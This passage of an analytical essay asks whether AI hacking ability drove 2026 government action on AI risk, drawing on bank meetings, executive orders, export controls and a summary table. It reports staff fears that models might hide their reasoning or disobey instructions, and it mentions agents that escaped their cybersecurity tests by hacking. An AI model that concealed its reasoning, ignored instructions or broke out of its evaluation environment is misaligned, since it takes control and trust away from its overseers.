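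Both companies had reasons to look responsible. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier, and a rule that applied to everyone would keep competitors from overtaking a company that slowed down. But delaying a model is expensive, and some of the companies' own staff shared the concern. In late November Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether they could safely release, or even reliably monitor, some unreleased models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarises those fears. Hacking was among the abilities that had advanced, but the employees worried mainly that models might hide their reasoning or disobey instructions.

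One disclosure that day brought the subject back to computer security. Unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, a mathematical way of protecting data that underlies two major encryption standards. This does not mean anyone can break the encryption. But if AI eventually broke a widely used method, the damage would be much harder to contain than the damage from a flaw in one program, because many unrelated systems would need new encryption at once.

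Congress had not acted on Amodei's main proposals. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had made an AI safety law more likely, but the new Congress would not meet until January. The measures being negotiated for the annual defence bill would tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips. The administration's visible steps in these months were the advice to patch, Mullin's planned call with industry and a change of cyber director.

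### Two readings of the year

On one reading, hacking did become the entry point, three years late. The Stimson Center supports this reading when it says that Mythos "shifted AI risk from theory to reality for many" and that the administration had until then been "adamantly laissez-faire" about AI. The centre thinks the reaction went too far and wants governments to spend more on resilience, so it had no reason to exaggerate Mythos's importance. But "AI risk" is a broad term, and "many" need not mean officials. The centre also slightly overstates the June order by describing the Treasury's clearinghouse as screening models before release. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws, and early access to models is a separate, voluntary arrangement.

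The other reading is that officials treated Mythos as an urgent security problem, and that only the later incidents made the case for worrying about AI catastrophe persuasive. The official texts fit this reading better. Between April and June, officials warned banks, advised businesses, ordered agencies to strengthen their networks and tried to keep two models from foreign armies. All of these measures make sense to someone who regards AI only as a powerful new hacking tool.

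| Official action in 2026 | Listed hacking as a serious risk? | Imposed binding limits on developers? | Accepted that it could be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meeting with US banks** (April) | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the unnamed sources were right about systemic risk |
| **UK ministers' letter** (April) | Yes | No | No |
| **Executive Order 14409** (June) | Yes, and no other AI danger | No, cooperation was voluntary | No |
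| **Export order on Mythos and Fable** (June) | Probably, though the stated fear was of foreign military use | Yes, for two weeks in full | No |
| **White House accord** (September) | Not its main subject | No | Unclear |

Cyber clearly became the entry point by the weakest test, which is whether officials listed hacking as a serious risk. Hacking even displaced biology in the June order. There is less evidence of binding safeguards. The government showed that it could shut a model down over a weekend, but it never wrote down what level of hacking ability would make it do so again.

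The case that cyber became the entry point looks weak on the stricter test of whether hacking persuaded officials that AI could be catastrophic. After July, company leaders and scientists spoke most openly of catastrophe, and most of them meant loss of control. Trump's answer to Amodei suggests that neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him. Private briefings may have been blunter than officials' public statements, as the account of the bank meeting hints.

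The two readings are also hard to separate. The agents that escaped their tests did so by hacking, during cybersecurity evaluations. A model that ignored its instructions would have been much less alarming if it could not break into other companies' systems. So hacking may have brought people to the larger argument indirectly, by providing the first vivid examples of loss of control. And because the first public incident came only three months after Mythos, nobody can know whether misuse alone would have persuaded officials given more time to think.

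Governments responded differently to the warnings about cyber than to the 2023 warning about biology, probably in part because different politicians were in office and not because of the dangers themselves. Heads of government accepted the biology warning within a year and without any attack. Rishi Sunak had chosen to host a summit on AI safety, and Biden was willing to make developers report their test results. Trump had campaigned against that approach and revoked Biden's order.
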